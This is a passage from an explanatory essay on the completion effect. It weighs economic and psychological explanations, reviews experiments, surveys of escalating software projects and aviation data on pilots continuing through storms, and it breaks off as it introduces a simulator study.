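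The later project in the experiment had also cost more, and at 9 months out of 15 it was not very close to the end, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of completion. It is more useful as a warning about judging other people's decisions, because a project that is certain to lose money overall can still be worth finishing.

### Do late projects carry less uncertainty?

A common defence of continuing a project is that managers know more about it when it is nearly finished. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* distinguishes two reasons a company may not know what a project will cost to complete. One is technical uncertainty about the time, effort and materials the work will take, which the company can resolve only by doing the work. The other is uncertainty about the prices and quantities of labour and materials, which comes from outside the company.

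Technical uncertainty gives a good reason to favour late projects. A drug that has passed most of its trials is a better investment than one that has passed none, even if both need the same amount of money from now on. In the 10 million dollar example, a company with 1 million left to pay should finish the 6 million dollar asset if the chance of success is above about 17 percent. With 9 million left, it should stop even if success were certain, because finishing would cost more than the asset is worth.

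But progress doesn't resolve every kind of doubt. The bad news in Conlon and Garland's experiments was a competitor's better product, and a company would learn little about how many customers the competitor will take by completing more of the engineering. Progress can also show that the product is poor. Managers who know more near the end should be better at stopping bad projects as well as more confident about good ones. And if they know that the finished asset is worth only $0.6 million, spending another $1 million on it isn't justified even if success is certain.

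Early in a project, the company can also learn from further spending whether it should stop. That possibility made another million worth spending in the example with a 20 percent chance of a 30 million dollar product. Near the end, there is usually little left to learn, so the last million is worth spending only if the product is expected to bring in at least that much.

Past spending can also be informative. McAfee and colleagues (2007), quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, consider a project whose total cost is unknown. They argue that past investment is irrelevant to the decision to continue only if the chance that the next bit of spending will finish the project stays constant. If that chance rises as spending continues, having spent a lot is a reason to go on.

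The last step of a project can be a better bet than the first, even when the project has gone badly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lost ring is in a desk with ten drawers, and that each drawer is equally likely to contain it. The first drawer then has a 5 percent chance of holding the ring. If the first nine drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the ring is in the desk falls to about 9 percent, but the last drawer is the only one it could be in. Opening that drawer is therefore more likely to turn up the ring than opening the first one was.

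This reasoning works because the searcher knows there are only ten drawers. A software team that has missed four deadlines may not know how many problems are left, and a fifth missed deadline could mean the end is further away than anyone thought. In that case the same reasoning favours stopping. McAfee and colleagues show that past spending can be informative, but managers still have to work out whether it favours continuing or stopping.

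*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* adds a more practical defence. People tend to be too optimistic about new projects, so someone who always switches to the most promising one may never finish anything. Switching also has costs. Both are good reasons to be suspicious of a proposal to drop a nearly finished project for an exciting new one. Neither justifies finishing a project that would be worth less than its remaining cost even if the company had nothing else to do.

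### Do the experiments leave out too much?

Another defence is that participants in these experiments have to guess things a real manager would know. Meyer repeats a criticism from 1984 that in most research on sunk costs, participants learned how much a project had cost and that it was doing badly, but not what revenue to expect. Continuing may then look like wasting more money when it is a good investment. This is a fair objection to the plane and submarine stories, because a student who reads that a president is still considering the project might reasonably assume that it can make some money.

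Tan and Yates (1995), in *Sunk Cost Effects*, tested part of this objection by giving participants estimates of future returns, which real decisions often involve but most experiments omit. The estimates weakened the sunk cost effect. So when a scenario omits them, at least some of the apparent bias probably comes from people supplying their own. Teaching people the relevant economic principles also reduced the effect significantly under some conditions.

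Information about the chance of success seems to help less. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism about a project leads people to continue it. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants the exact chance of success, which left them little room to inflate it. These participants still showed the sunk cost effect. However, they could have made different guesses about how much a success would be worth, so missing information could still explain some of the effect.

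Experiments that resemble real investment decisions also give mixed results. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) asked people who had made an initial investment whether to invest more to continue the project, and found no standard sunk cost bias. *A Behavioral Study on Abandonment Decisions in Multistage Projects* (2020) compared projects that people could review at every stage with projects that offered fewer reviews, and found, as earlier research had, that people tend to delay abandoning a project. Neither study isolates the effect of being close to completion.

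Boehne and Paese's experiment is still the most direct answer to the objection as it applies to completion itself. Missing information may well make the completion effect look larger or less rational than it is, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Can stopping damage a reputation?

A company that abandons a project may lose the trust of customers who were waiting for the product, or of suppliers who invested in it. If stopping would do damage worth *D*, the rule changes, and the company should continue when *pV* − *R* > *S* − *D*.

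Near the end of a project, even a small amount of reputational damage from stopping can make finishing the better choice. Finishing the $0.6 million asset from 90 percent complete loses $0.4 million, so finishing is better if stopping would do more than $0.4 million of damage. At 10 percent complete, the damage would have to exceed $8.4 million. Reputation is therefore a much more plausible excuse for continuing near the end of a project than near the start, and an outsider will find it hard to check. But launching a bad product can also damage a company's reputation, and that harm should be subtracted from the value of the finished project.

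The evidence that companies continue for this reason is thin. In *Project Termination Announcements*, Statman and Sepe compared normative and behavioural explanations of how companies end projects, using cases such as Texas Instruments' failed venture into home computers. Their evidence fitted the behavioural explanation. This makes it harder to argue that companies stop projects when they should, but it doesn't measure how much reputation a company loses by stopping.

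A manager may also continue a project to protect her reputation, which can be good for her career but bad for the company. Meyer asked participants whether a different decision could limit their career opportunities or promotions, but this was not among the five statements he identified as influencing the decision to continue. Those five included being close to the end and not wanting to waste the investment. However, people may not like to admit to career worries, and participants had little reason to worry about their careers because the project was imaginary.

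*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes an unpublished 2001 study that reportedly found companies were significantly more likely to cancel projects when their top managers left. If stopping mainly hurt the company's reputation, a new manager would have the same reason to continue as the old one. The finding fits better with managers continuing projects to protect themselves, but new managers may also cancel projects to make room for their own.

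## Why would nearness to the end make people continue?

Boehne and Paese's participants knew the sales price and still finished developments at a loss, so something other than profit must have influenced them. Psychologists have suggested that as the end approaches, people might adopt finishing as their goal, feel a stronger urge to finish, value the result more, or pay less attention to the alternatives. These could all happen at once, and few of the experiments can distinguish between them.

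### Finishing as the new goal

Conlon and Garland based their explanation, goal substitution, on a 1979 paper by Brockner, Shaw and Rubin. Brockner, Shaw and Rubin argued that people's reasons for investing may be economic at first and then change as they invest more, partly because they think they are closer to the goal. Conlon and Garland proposed that the goal itself may change, so that people who started out wanting a profit end up wanting only to complete what they started. That change alone wouldn't make anyone keener to continue at 90 percent complete than at 10 percent, so the explanation must also assume that the motivation to reach a goal grows as the goal gets closer.

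They offered this as speculation and did not ask the students in either experiment what they were trying to achieve. But if finishing does replace profit as the aim, news about profit should matter less near the end, and Boehne and Paese's result fits that prediction.

Conlon and Garland's own first experiment fits less well. Someone who only wants to finish has no reason to care about a superior rival, yet students showed no sign of reacting less to one when the project was nearly finished.

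A minority of students could still have switched goals without the experiment detecting it. Suppose two in five students with a nearly finished project stopped caring about the rival, while the others cared as much as before. The average drop in willingness caused by a superior rival would shrink from 23 points to 14. The experiment could easily have missed that change, though it would probably have detected a switch by everyone. The results fit better with people who want both to finish and to make money, and will give up some profit to finish.

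### The pull of the goal and the fear of its costs

In the 1940s, the psychologist Neal Miller studied animals that both want and fear the same thing, such as food in a place where they got an electric shock. According to his approach-avoidance theory (1944), the tendencies to approach and to avoid both get stronger as the animal gets closer, but avoidance strengthens faster. Judson Brown (1948) tested this by putting rats in harnesses and measuring how hard they pulled towards food or away from the site of a shock. The pull away from the shock weakened much more with distance than the pull towards the food.

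On a graph, the two tendencies form sloping lines called gradients. Let *d* be the share of the distance still to go. The pull of the goal is *a* − *md*, and the fear is *b* − *nd*. The lines cross where *d* = (*b* − *a*)/(*n* − *m*), and the animal stops there or goes back and forth. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens on either side of that point, and its second half swaps the two slopes.

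| | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear has the steeper slope** | | | |
| Pull (10 − 4*d*) | 6.4 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Fear (12 − 8*d*) | 4.8 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Result | continue | undecided | stop |
| **Pull has the steeper slope** | | | |
| Pull (12 − 8*d*) | 4.8 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Fear (10 − 4*d*) | 6.4 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Result | stop | undecided | continue |

In Miller's theory, fear rises more steeply than the pull of the goal as people get closer to the end. The theory therefore predicts the opposite of a completion effect, because people should start willingly and become reluctant near the end. Fear and the pull of the goal can explain late persistence only if the pull rises more steeply than the fear.

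Whether people become more willing to continue near the end also depends on what they fear. Fear of the expense should ease as the project progresses, because there is less left to pay, so willingness to continue would rise even if the pull of the goal stayed the same. But if people fear a public failure, that fear may be worst in the week before launch, and the theory would predict that they become more reluctant to go ahead.

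Conlon and Garland's students became more willing to continue as completion rose. If attraction and fear were the forces that moved them, attraction must have grown faster than fear. But this infers the growth rates from the result they are supposed to explain. Surveys of software projects have the same problem when they use the completion effect itself as their measure of approach-avoidance theory. A proper test would measure attraction and fear separately at several stages of a project, which none of the experiments discussed here did.

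### Working faster near a reward

In the early 1930s, Clark Hull observed that animals move faster as they get closer to a goal. Ting uses this pattern, called the goal gradient, to explain why people persist with nearly finished projects. It is harder to show in people than in animals. Oleg Urminsky, quoted by the business school Chicago Booth, points out that people often can't tell how much progress each step makes. A loyalty card solves this problem by counting the steps.

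*The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected* (Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng, 2006) found that customers in a café's reward programme bought coffee more often as they got closer to a free one. The researchers also gave some customers an ordinary card with room for 10 stamps and others a 12-stamp card with two stamps already on it, so both groups had to buy 10 coffees. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, the median time to fill the card was 15 days for the ordinary card and 10 days for the one with the head start.

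The two extra stamps changed only how far along the customers seemed to be. Kivetz and colleagues explain the result with a model in which effort depends on the proportion of the original distance that remains. At the start, a customer with the ordinary card has 100 percent of the distance left, and one with the 12-stamp card has 83 percent (10/12). After five purchases, they have 50 and 42 percent left. The customer with the 12-stamp card is always proportionally closer, although both have the same number of coffees left to buy. A lower remaining cost therefore can't explain the difference, though it might in Conlon and Garland's experiments.

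Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), whose work Ting cites, offer one possible reason for the goal gradient. People may judge their position by how far they fall short of a goal, and be more sensitive to changes when the shortfall is small. Going from one stamp short to none would then matter much more to them than going from 10 short to 9. This makes the last step feel more worthwhile than the first, even if it takes the same effort.

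Buying coffee faster differs from persisting with a bad goal, however. The free coffee was worth having, and nobody gave the customers a reason to stop. Someone who buys her ninth coffee on Tuesday instead of Thursday gets the free one sooner and may be no worse off. She might also stop at once if the café announced that the free drink would be one she dislikes. To test that, the café would have to tell both customers with one stamp and customers with nine, and compare how many in each group kept buying.

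*The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected* also reports that internet users who rated songs in return for gift certificates visited the site more often, rated more songs per visit and persisted longer as they got closer to the reward. Persisting longer resembles what a project manager does more than buying coffee sooner does, but the gift certificate, like the free coffee, was a goal worth reaching.

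### Does the goal seem more valuable as it gets closer?

Ting ran an experiment in which continuing could be a mistake. 186 students paid points to draw balls from a bingo cage, hoping to find the winning one. Half of the conditions began with 10 balls, and the others began with 15 balls and five free draws. Students who didn't find the winning ball in their free draws therefore also had 10 balls left, and they paid the same prices to continue. After the seventh paid draw, each further draw cost more than it was worth on average.

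Students who had started with free draws paid for an average of 5.32 draws before stopping, compared with 4.75 for the others. They were also more likely to continue past the seventh paid draw. Like the free stamps on the coffee card, the free draws put students proportionally closer to the end without changing what remained. This is a better test of the completion effect than the coffee card because it includes a point where people should stop.

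The mistakes were very small, though. In a sample trial from the dissertation, the eighth draw cost 170 points for a one-in-three chance of winning 500, an average loss of about 3 points, and the points had no cash value. Students with free draws also won more often, so they may have been more relaxed about spending. Ting designed the next experiment partly to avoid this problem.

Ting also found that students who faced cheaper draws persisted longer, and took this as evidence against the sunk cost effect. But cheaper draws reduce what a student has already spent and, for most of the trial, also make the next draw a better bet. The students may have persisted because of the better bet, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of past spending.

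The bingo experiment shows that people persist more when they are proportionally closer to a goal, but not why. Ting proposes that this is because people value a goal more as they approach it. In the second experiment, 151 students solved word puzzles to earn a coffee mug. After the first part, they were about half, two thirds or three quarters of the way to earning it, depending on their group. Each student then adjusted a rectangle on a screen to represent the mug, on the theory that people see things as bigger when they value them more. Finally, they could work on a word search for as long as they liked.

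The average rectangle grew from 11.3 square inches in the group furthest from the mug to 12.8 in the middle group and 14.4 in the closest. Time spent on the word search, adjusted for how many problems students had already solved, rose from 13.4 minutes to 15.8 and 17.5. A statistical analysis suggested that the increase in value explained the increase in persistence. But the closest group had about 10 words left to find, compared with about 20 for the furthest, so it had a better chance of winning. Ting acknowledges that greater confidence in finishing could explain earlier completion effects, and it could explain this one too.

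Two more experiments measured value in money. Students could win a large chocolate bar by solving enough anagrams, and would otherwise get a small one. Some needed 20 correct answers and others needed 25, so the same score put the first group closer to the large bar. All the students named the price at which they would sell each bar, then worked on more anagrams, two of which had no solution. Ting measured persistence by the time they spent on those two.

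| | Price of large bar | Price of small bar | Minutes on unsolvable anagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (119 students), closer | $2.33 | $1.28 | 1.72 |
| First experiment, further away | $2.25 | $1.40 | 1.33 |
| Second experiment (36 students), closer | $2.50 | $1.64 | 1.78 |
| Second experiment, further away | $1.83 | $1.59 | 1.23 |

The selling prices help with the problem of confidence, because a chocolate bar should be worth the same to someone whether or not she expects to win it. In both experiments, the gap between the two prices was wider for students closer to winning. Ting concluded that nearness makes the goal more valuable and the alternative less valuable.

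The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. In the first experiment, students who were closer to finishing priced the small bar lower, but neither that difference nor the one for the large bar was reliable by itself. In the second, the closer students priced the small bar slightly higher, so the wider gap came entirely from the large bar. Students also named their prices before learning how many anagrams they had solved, so they had only a rough idea of how close they were. Persistence was not clearly irrational either, because nobody had told them that some anagrams were impossible.

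### Do people stop noticing alternatives?

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Holton, Grohn and colleagues proposed that progress draws people's attention towards their current goal and away from others. Thirty adults played a fishing game in a brain scanner. On each turn they chose octopus, crab or fish, and the amount on offer went into their net. Each full net earned them 25 pence. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched had to empty it first. The amounts changed from turn to turn, sometimes drastically, so someone with half a net of crab might find that crab had become scarce or fish plentiful.

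To identify good decisions, Holton and colleagues used a computer model that simulated future offers and chose the seafood likely to fill the net soonest. Players stuck with their current choice longer than the model did, and the gap grew as the net filled. The model already accounted for how little a nearly full net needs, so a sensible response to the small amount of work left doesn't fully explain the players' persistence. Persisting also lost them real money, though only a few pence.

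Players might switch out of temptation, when another kind of seafood became more plentiful, or out of frustration, when their current kind became scarce. Both influenced players' decisions less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation weakened more. The attention explanation predicts this, because someone focused on crab should still notice a shortage of crab but may overlook a glut of fish.

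After leaving the scanner, the players also took a memory test between turns. The three creatures appeared for half a second, and players then clicked where each had been. They were faster and more accurate for the creature they were collecting, although the test had no effect on their catch. Players with a bigger advantage for that creature tended to persist too long in the main game (a correlation of 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73).

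The scans showed that, between decisions, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (an area low in the middle of the front of the brain) tracked how full the net was. This link was stronger in players who persisted more. In a separate study of 23 patients with brain damage, the four with damage in that area persisted less than the other patients and less than healthy people of the same age. A group of five, including those four, also filled their nets faster than the other patients. The patient results are evidence that the area contributes to excess persistence, but they come from very few people.

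The role of attention is less certain because the evidence is correlational. Paying attention to crab may make people stick with it, or being committed to crab may make them pay attention to it. The game has the same confound as the radar-blank plane, since a fuller net has usually taken more turns to fill. Holton and colleagues describe excess persistence as the sunk cost fallacy, and their results can't show how much of that persistence comes from being close to the end.

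### Does the competition look less threatening near the end?

Fading attention might also change how people see a competitor. That could explain why students in Conlon and Garland's first experiment rated the competitor's threat about 10 points lower when their project was nearly finished, although the second experiment found no reliable difference.

If a lower sense of threat were the main cause of the completion effect, willingness should rise at about the same time as the threat rating falls. But the threat rating fell by 10 points, about 7 of them before the halfway point, while willingness rose by 13 points, about 8 of them after it. These are averages from one experiment and are all subject to chance, so they count only slightly against the idea.

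A superior rival also differs from a better alternative because it lowers the value of the company's own product, much like a shortage of crab in the fishing game, and doesn't give the company anything else to do with the money. People in the game stayed more sensitive to this kind of news, while their attention to alternatives faded. That may be why Conlon and Garland found no sign that students reacted less to the rival near the end.

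If that is right, managers with a nearly finished product may still respond to bad news about it that reaches them, but give little thought to better uses for the money. Conlon and Garland suggested that people might consider such opportunity costs less carefully when a project is nearly complete. They did not test this, but researchers could do so quite easily by giving students a scenario with a second project to fund.

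### Reluctance to undo progress

People may also continue because changing course would erase something they have done. In *Doubling-Back Aversion*, Cho and Critcher (2025) report four studies with 2,524 US adults. Participants were reluctant to take a more efficient route to a goal if it meant undoing progress they had already made. This happened both when they walked through a virtual world and in other tasks.

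Suppose a software team is 80 percent of the way through a product and needs 10 more weeks. It could build the same product in six weeks by deleting its code and starting again with better tools. Restarting would save four weeks, but it would erase the team's progress and raise the share of work left from 20 percent to 100 percent. Cho and Critcher separated these two effects and found that each made people more reluctant to restart.

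The first component concerns past work, as the sunk cost effect does, and the second concerns the finish ahead. Both involve a choice between two routes to the same goal, so the research is more relevant to teams that should redesign a product than to teams that should cancel one. In the radar-blank plane example, the president is choosing whether to finish the plane or cancel it.

A reluctance to delete progress may help to explain the fishing game, though. Players who switched had to empty their nets, so they could have persisted because they hated to lose the catch, even if they had noticed every better offer. Researchers could test this by letting players put a half-full net aside and return to it later. If players still ignored better offers, this reluctance would be a less likely explanation.

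### Which explanations can be told apart?

The experiments show that a sensible response to low remaining cost can't explain everything. The free bingo draws left the remaining cost unchanged, and the model in the fishing game accounted for it, but people still persisted too long in both. The evidence also gives reason to doubt that the goal of finishing entirely replaces the goal of profit for most people. And willingness to continue rose near the end of Conlon and Garland's imaginary projects, when it should have fallen if fear of a project's costs grew faster than the pull of finishing.

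Past investment is harder to rule out, and the most recent evidence suggests it still matters. Bogdanov and colleagues paid people for projects they advanced by solving arithmetic problems. In experiments with 36 and 89 participants, people were much more willing to solve a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. But participants knew that a second problem might follow the first and that the second would be the last, so those who had invested more were also closer to the end.

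A second comparison in those experiments avoids this issue by including only people who had one problem left. Those whose first problem had been hard were more willing to continue, but only when the next problem was also hard. Bogdanov and colleagues note that having just solved a hard problem might have made people more confident about another, so even this difference may not be purely an effect of past effort.

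Researchers cannot yet confidently distinguish between the goal gradient, rising value and selective attention. All three predict more persistence near the end, and each could cause the others. Someone who values a goal more will probably pay more attention to it, and someone who thinks about little else may come to value it more. Ting's statistical analyses and Holton and colleagues' correlations fit the explanations these researchers propose, but neither study directly changed the supposed cause to see whether persistence changed too.

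An experiment could distinguish between these two explanations by having some participants study a good alternative just before they decide whether to continue. If people persist because they have stopped noticing alternatives, studying one should remove much of the completion effect. If they persist because the goal itself has become more valuable to them, they should still turn the alternative down after studying it.

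## Does the effect appear in real projects and operations?

Software projects and aviation show signs of the completion effect, but no field study discussed here shows that nearness to the end caused people to continue. In real projects, unlike in experiments, spending, elapsed time and completion usually rise together, and the quality of the surviving projects changes too.

Venture capital investors typically fund a start-up in rounds, so a company seeking its fourth round has usually absorbed more money and time than one seeking its first, and may be closer to a sale or stock market listing. If investors rarely abandon companies in late rounds, either past spending or nearness to a payout could explain it. Counting rounds can't separate the two explanations, partly because nobody knows in advance how many rounds a company will need.

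Companies that reach later rounds may also be better. Suppose investors start with 100 companies, 40 of them weak, and drop half of the remaining weak ones before each round. They drop 20 of 100 companies, then 10 of 80, then 5 of 70. The share dropped falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent, even though the investors remain equally good at spotting weak companies.

Progress is also hard to measure. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, describe a "90% complete" syndrome, in which programmers' estimates of finished work climb steadily to about 90 percent and then hardly move. Some teams report being 90 percent complete for half of a project's duration. Their managers may feel close to the end for a year or more when they are far from it. And since stuck projects spend longer at "90 percent", researchers surveying failing projects would find many that were reported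 as almost finished, even if seeming close to completion had no influence on anyone's decision to continue.

### What auditors reported about software projects

Keil and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large-scale field survey of escalation in software projects. One case they use to introduce the problem is a child support system for California, which Lockheed Martin had a $75.5 million contract to develop by September 1995. The project soon ran into cost overruns and political struggles, but the state continued it until November 1997, by which time it had spent $100 million directly.

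The researchers sent questionnaires to 2,231 American members of a professional association for information systems auditors, and 579 replied. Auditors were a sensible choice because they see many projects and their careers rarely depend on any one of them. A random 70 percent received questions about a troubled project that kept getting resources when it should have been stopped or redirected. The rest received questions about a completed project that had gone smoothly enough that they never thought it should be stopped or redirected.

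Keil and colleagues estimated how common escalation is from the responses of 361 auditors who had at least three years' experience and had worked on at least five projects. On average, these auditors said that 38 percent of their last five projects had escalated, and 30 percent of all the projects they had worked with. They estimated the industry-wide figure at 38 percent. The often quoted estimate that 30 to 40 percent of software projects escalate comes from these figures.

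That estimate includes projects that needed only a change of direction, and it relies on the auditors' opinion of what should have happened. Auditors also rated 23 percent of the escalated projects as completed and successful, so continuing did not always end badly, though some of those projects may have recovered because somebody eventually redirected them. A project also counted as escalating even if the person in charge never received the bad news, so some managers may have continued because they didn't know the project was failing rather than because it was nearly finished.

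For each project, the auditors marked whether certain attitudes and behaviours were present in the person responsible for continuing it. Two items measured the completion effect: "we have come too far to quit now" and "we are so close to the end of the project, we should keep going". Keil and colleagues compared the resulting score with measures based on three other explanations: reluctance to admit a mistake, sunk costs, and managers who conceal bad news or put their own interests first.

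They ran a separate regression for each explanation, with project size included every time. The table shows how strongly each measure went with escalation.

| Measure of the decision maker | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Argued that the project was too far along or too close to the end to stop | 21.3 | 8.1 to 53.8 |
| Concealed, distorted or softened bad news | 7.3 | 2.5 to 21.1 |
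| Gave past investment as a reason to continue | 4.2 | 2.1 to 8.2 |
| Acted from self-interest or had career reasons to avoid bad news | 3.7 | 1.2 to 11.5 |
| Would look bad to others if the project stopped, or others saw it as that person's "baby" | 3.6 | 1.5 to 8.4 |
| Started the project or repeatedly supported it | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.8 |

An odds ratio of 21 compares odds rather than probabilities, so it does not mean that escalation was 21 times as likely. If half of the projects without these attitudes escalated, giving odds of one to one, the odds with both attitudes present would be about 21 to one, or roughly a 96 percent chance. The association is still very strong, and the lower end of the confidence interval for this odds ratio is almost twice the odds ratio for sunk costs.

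Keil and colleagues then tested each model on 80 projects that they had not used to build it.

| Model based on | Escalated projects identified | Smooth projects identified | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 72% | 81% | 75% |
| Concealment and self-interest | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| Sunk cost | 83% | 38% | 70% |
| Self-justification | 87% | 43% | 75% |

The completion model was the only one to classify more than 70 percent of each group correctly. Its overall accuracy, shown in the last column, is much less impressive. About 73 percent of the projects in the survey had escalated, so labelling every project as escalated would have been right almost as often. The completion model's advantage was in recognising smooth projects, and the test included only about 21 of those.

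### Why the survey can't settle the question

The two completion items record what a manager argued, not how close the project was to being finished, and a manager can say that the end is close when it isn't. Only one of the items is clearly about being close to the end. The other, "We have come too far to quit now," fits sunk cost at least as well as completion, since it refers to how far the project has already come.

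The auditors' answers about sunk cost and completion also overlapped. Keil and colleagues dropped a second sunk cost item, that there was "too much invested to quit", because it correlated so strongly with the completion score (0.74), which left one item for sunk cost and two for completion. They acknowledge that auditors may have inferred one attitude from the other. They never put both scores into the same regression, so the odds ratio of 21 doesn't show what completion adds after accounting for past spending. Work by Keil and two other colleagues in 1995 had suggested that sunk cost was the stronger of the two.

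A bigger problem is that the survey compares escalated projects with smooth ones, where nobody has suggested stopping and so nobody needs to argue that the project is too close to the end to stop. Suppose that 60 percent of managers make this argument whenever a project is in trouble, and that it never changes a decision. The survey would still find the attitude in 60 percent of the escalated projects and almost none of the smooth ones. A fairer comparison would be with troubled projects that managers stopped. If those managers had been just as likely to say that the end was close, the argument would be a poor explanation for continuing.

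This flaw also favors the sunk cost measure, because managers of smooth projects have no need to cite past investment either. So it doesn't explain why the completion measure did better, though differences in the number and wording of the items might.

Finally, the auditors knew how the projects had turned out. They may remember a manager who insisted that a project was nearly done as stubborn if it failed, but as a good leader if it succeeded. Keil and colleagues recognise this risk, and reply that about half a dozen factors did not differ between the two groups, so auditors weren't simply attributing every fault to the bad projects. The results also followed the same pattern whether auditors had joined a project early or late. This makes guessing less likely, but an auditor who was there from the start can still reinterpret what she saw.

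The survey is therefore decent evidence that people in failing software projects justify continuing by saying the project is nearly finished, but much weaker evidence that being nearly finished causes them to continue.

More recent research suggests that the reasons for continuing also change as a project proceeds. In *Rethinking Project Escalation*, Berente, Salge and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 15 published cases of large, troubled information systems projects. Before approval, decision makers tended to talk about innovation and return on investment. After approval, they were more concerned with costs, technical constraints and management issues.

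This resembles goal substitution, because the expected return becomes less prominent once the work is under way. But the change Berente and colleagues describe happens around approval, when most of the work still lies ahead. The change could also be reasonable, because people who have approved a project then have to manage it. All 15 projects were in escalation situations, so they can't show whether managers who stopped early reasoned differently.

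### Airliners and thunderstorms

Aviation data avoid some of these problems because radar records each plane's distance from its destination and the weather ahead of it, so the data don't depend on anyone's memory.

In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) examined 63 hours of stormy weather around Dallas-Fort Worth in 1997. About 4,300 planes arrived, and 1,279 of them met storms a total of 1,952 times. For each encounter, the researchers recorded whether the pilot flew through or around the storm.

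Pilots became far more willing to fly through heavy weather close to landing. More than 25 kilometres from the airport, they flew through it in 157 of 611 encounters, or 26 percent. Within 25 kilometres, they did so in 266 of 297, or 90 percent. (Heavy weather here means level 3 or above on a six-level scale of rainfall intensity. Air traffic controllers generally expect pilots to avoid it.)

Past investment is unlikely to explain this difference, because a plane takes only a few minutes to go from 60 kilometres from the runway to 20. The radar data therefore separate nearness from time already spent better than a survey of projects could.

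Rhoda and Pawlak found that the strength of a storm predicted pilots' decisions well farther from the airport, but they found no relationship between the weather and those decisions near it. Pilots may still respond to bad news at the end of a flight. They flew around so few storms near the airport that the researchers had very little variation to explain and could have missed a real response to the weather.

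### Is it simply harder to turn away late?

A pilot who avoids a storm far from the airport usually turns slightly and then returns to course, which adds little to the journey. In the Dallas data, pilots who turned away within 25 kilometres of the airport flew much longer routes on average than those who continued. Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002), in *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace Above Memphis, Tennessee*, explain that a pilot who turns away near the airport usually loses her place in the landing queue. She may then have to fly back among storms she has just avoided, and if fuel is short she may have to land at another airport.

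So a pilot with no special desire to finish could still behave this way. Suppose avoiding a storm adds 4 minutes far from the airport and 20 minutes close to it. A pilot who weighs danger against delay the same way throughout the flight would accept five times as much danger near the end. This differs from the usual project, where continuing takes fewer resources as the end approaches, because here turning away causes a longer delay instead.

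Pilots near the ground may also know less about the storm, and they are busier. They may not be able to tilt the radar high enough to see the storm's core, and reflections from the ground can clutter the display. Rhoda and Pawlak tested part of this explanation by comparing planes that flew straight in to land with planes that had to make sharp turns first, which adds to the workload and can interfere with the radar. The two groups flew through heavy weather about equally often (85 percent of the time for planes that turned and 88 percent for planes that flew straight in), but only 16 encounters involved planes flying straight in.

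The behaviour of other pilots seems to matter more. Near the airport, over 90 percent of planes following a recent route through heavy weather went through it. Among planes with nobody ahead of them in the previous ten minutes, only 43 percent did (22 of 51). That is still more than the 26 percent for lead planes at all distances, so some difference remains, but it is much smaller than the one between 26 and 90 percent for all planes. (Some of the smaller counts in the report don't add up, so these comparisons are rough.)

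According to Rhoda and colleagues, nearly all pilots in the last 10 to 15 miles before landing stay on course, even when strong storms move into their path, until at least one pilot turns away. Nearness alone doesn't easily explain this, because the next pilot will soon be just as close to the runway. Pilots seem to treat the plane ahead as evidence that the route is safe, and to change their minds when a plane turns away.

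The Memphis research compared 728 planes arriving there with 1,187 planes passing overhead during the same storms. On a flat radar map, the arriving pilots appeared to fly through at least moderate rain 414 times and those passing overhead 369 times. When Rhoda and colleagues took altitude into account, the arriving pilots still did so hundreds of times, but those passing overhead did so only six times. Planes at cruising altitude can often fly over a storm, and in 157 of the 369 cases they were above all the measurable rain. This comparison is therefore better evidence about altitude and room to manoeuvre than about being close to a destination.

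Also, a pilot who avoids a storm usually still lands at the same airport, so the choice is mostly between a direct route and a detour, not between finishing and giving up. In that sense, the pilot's decision is closer to Cho and Critcher's experiments on reluctance to double back than to cancelling the radar-blank plane.

### Private pilots who fly into cloud

Diverting a small plane in bad weather is more like abandoning a project, because the pilot may have to give up on reaching the destination. Many private pilots are qualified to fly only when they can see where they are going. O'Hare and Owen report in *Cross-Country VFR Accidents* that when flights made by sight enter cloud or poor visibility, the fatality rate is more than four times that of small-plane accidents generally.

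Batt and O'Hare (2005), in *General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather*, examined 491 Australian accident and incident reports. In 280 reports, a pilot flying by sight ended up in cloud or poor visibility. In another 60, the pilot made a precautionary landing, and in the other 151, the pilot avoided the weather in some other way. The chance of flying into cloud rose during the flight and peaked in the last 20 percent of the distance.

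This research is most useful for distinguishing absolute from relative distance. The three groups differed little in kilometres but markedly in the proportion of the flight they had completed. Someone 90 percent of the way through a short flight can have flown less far than someone halfway through a long one. If the proportion matters more than the kilometres, the pattern looks more like a completion effect than a sunk cost effect.

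Batt and O'Hare suggest that the midpoint of a flight can be a psychological turning point, but a more sensible explanation is that the destination is closer than the starting point from then on. A pilot who has flown 160 kilometres of a 200-kilometre route has 40 kilometres left, but would have to fly 160 to return. Landing in a field is also risky, and pilots who made precautionary landings were the most likely to damage their planes. Later in a flight, the weather may also have had more time to depart from the forecast.

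The reports can't show how many pilots met bad weather near the end and turned away without anyone reporting it. If pilots who divert early are more likely to go unrecorded, or if bad weather is more common later in flights, the peak in the last 20 percent is weak evidence of pilots' willingness to continue.

### When the weather turns bad in a simulator

In *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) used a simulator to control when pilots met bad weather on a cross-country flight. Conditions deteriorated either early or late in the flight, and the researchers measured how far and for how long pilots flew into the bad weather before diverting.

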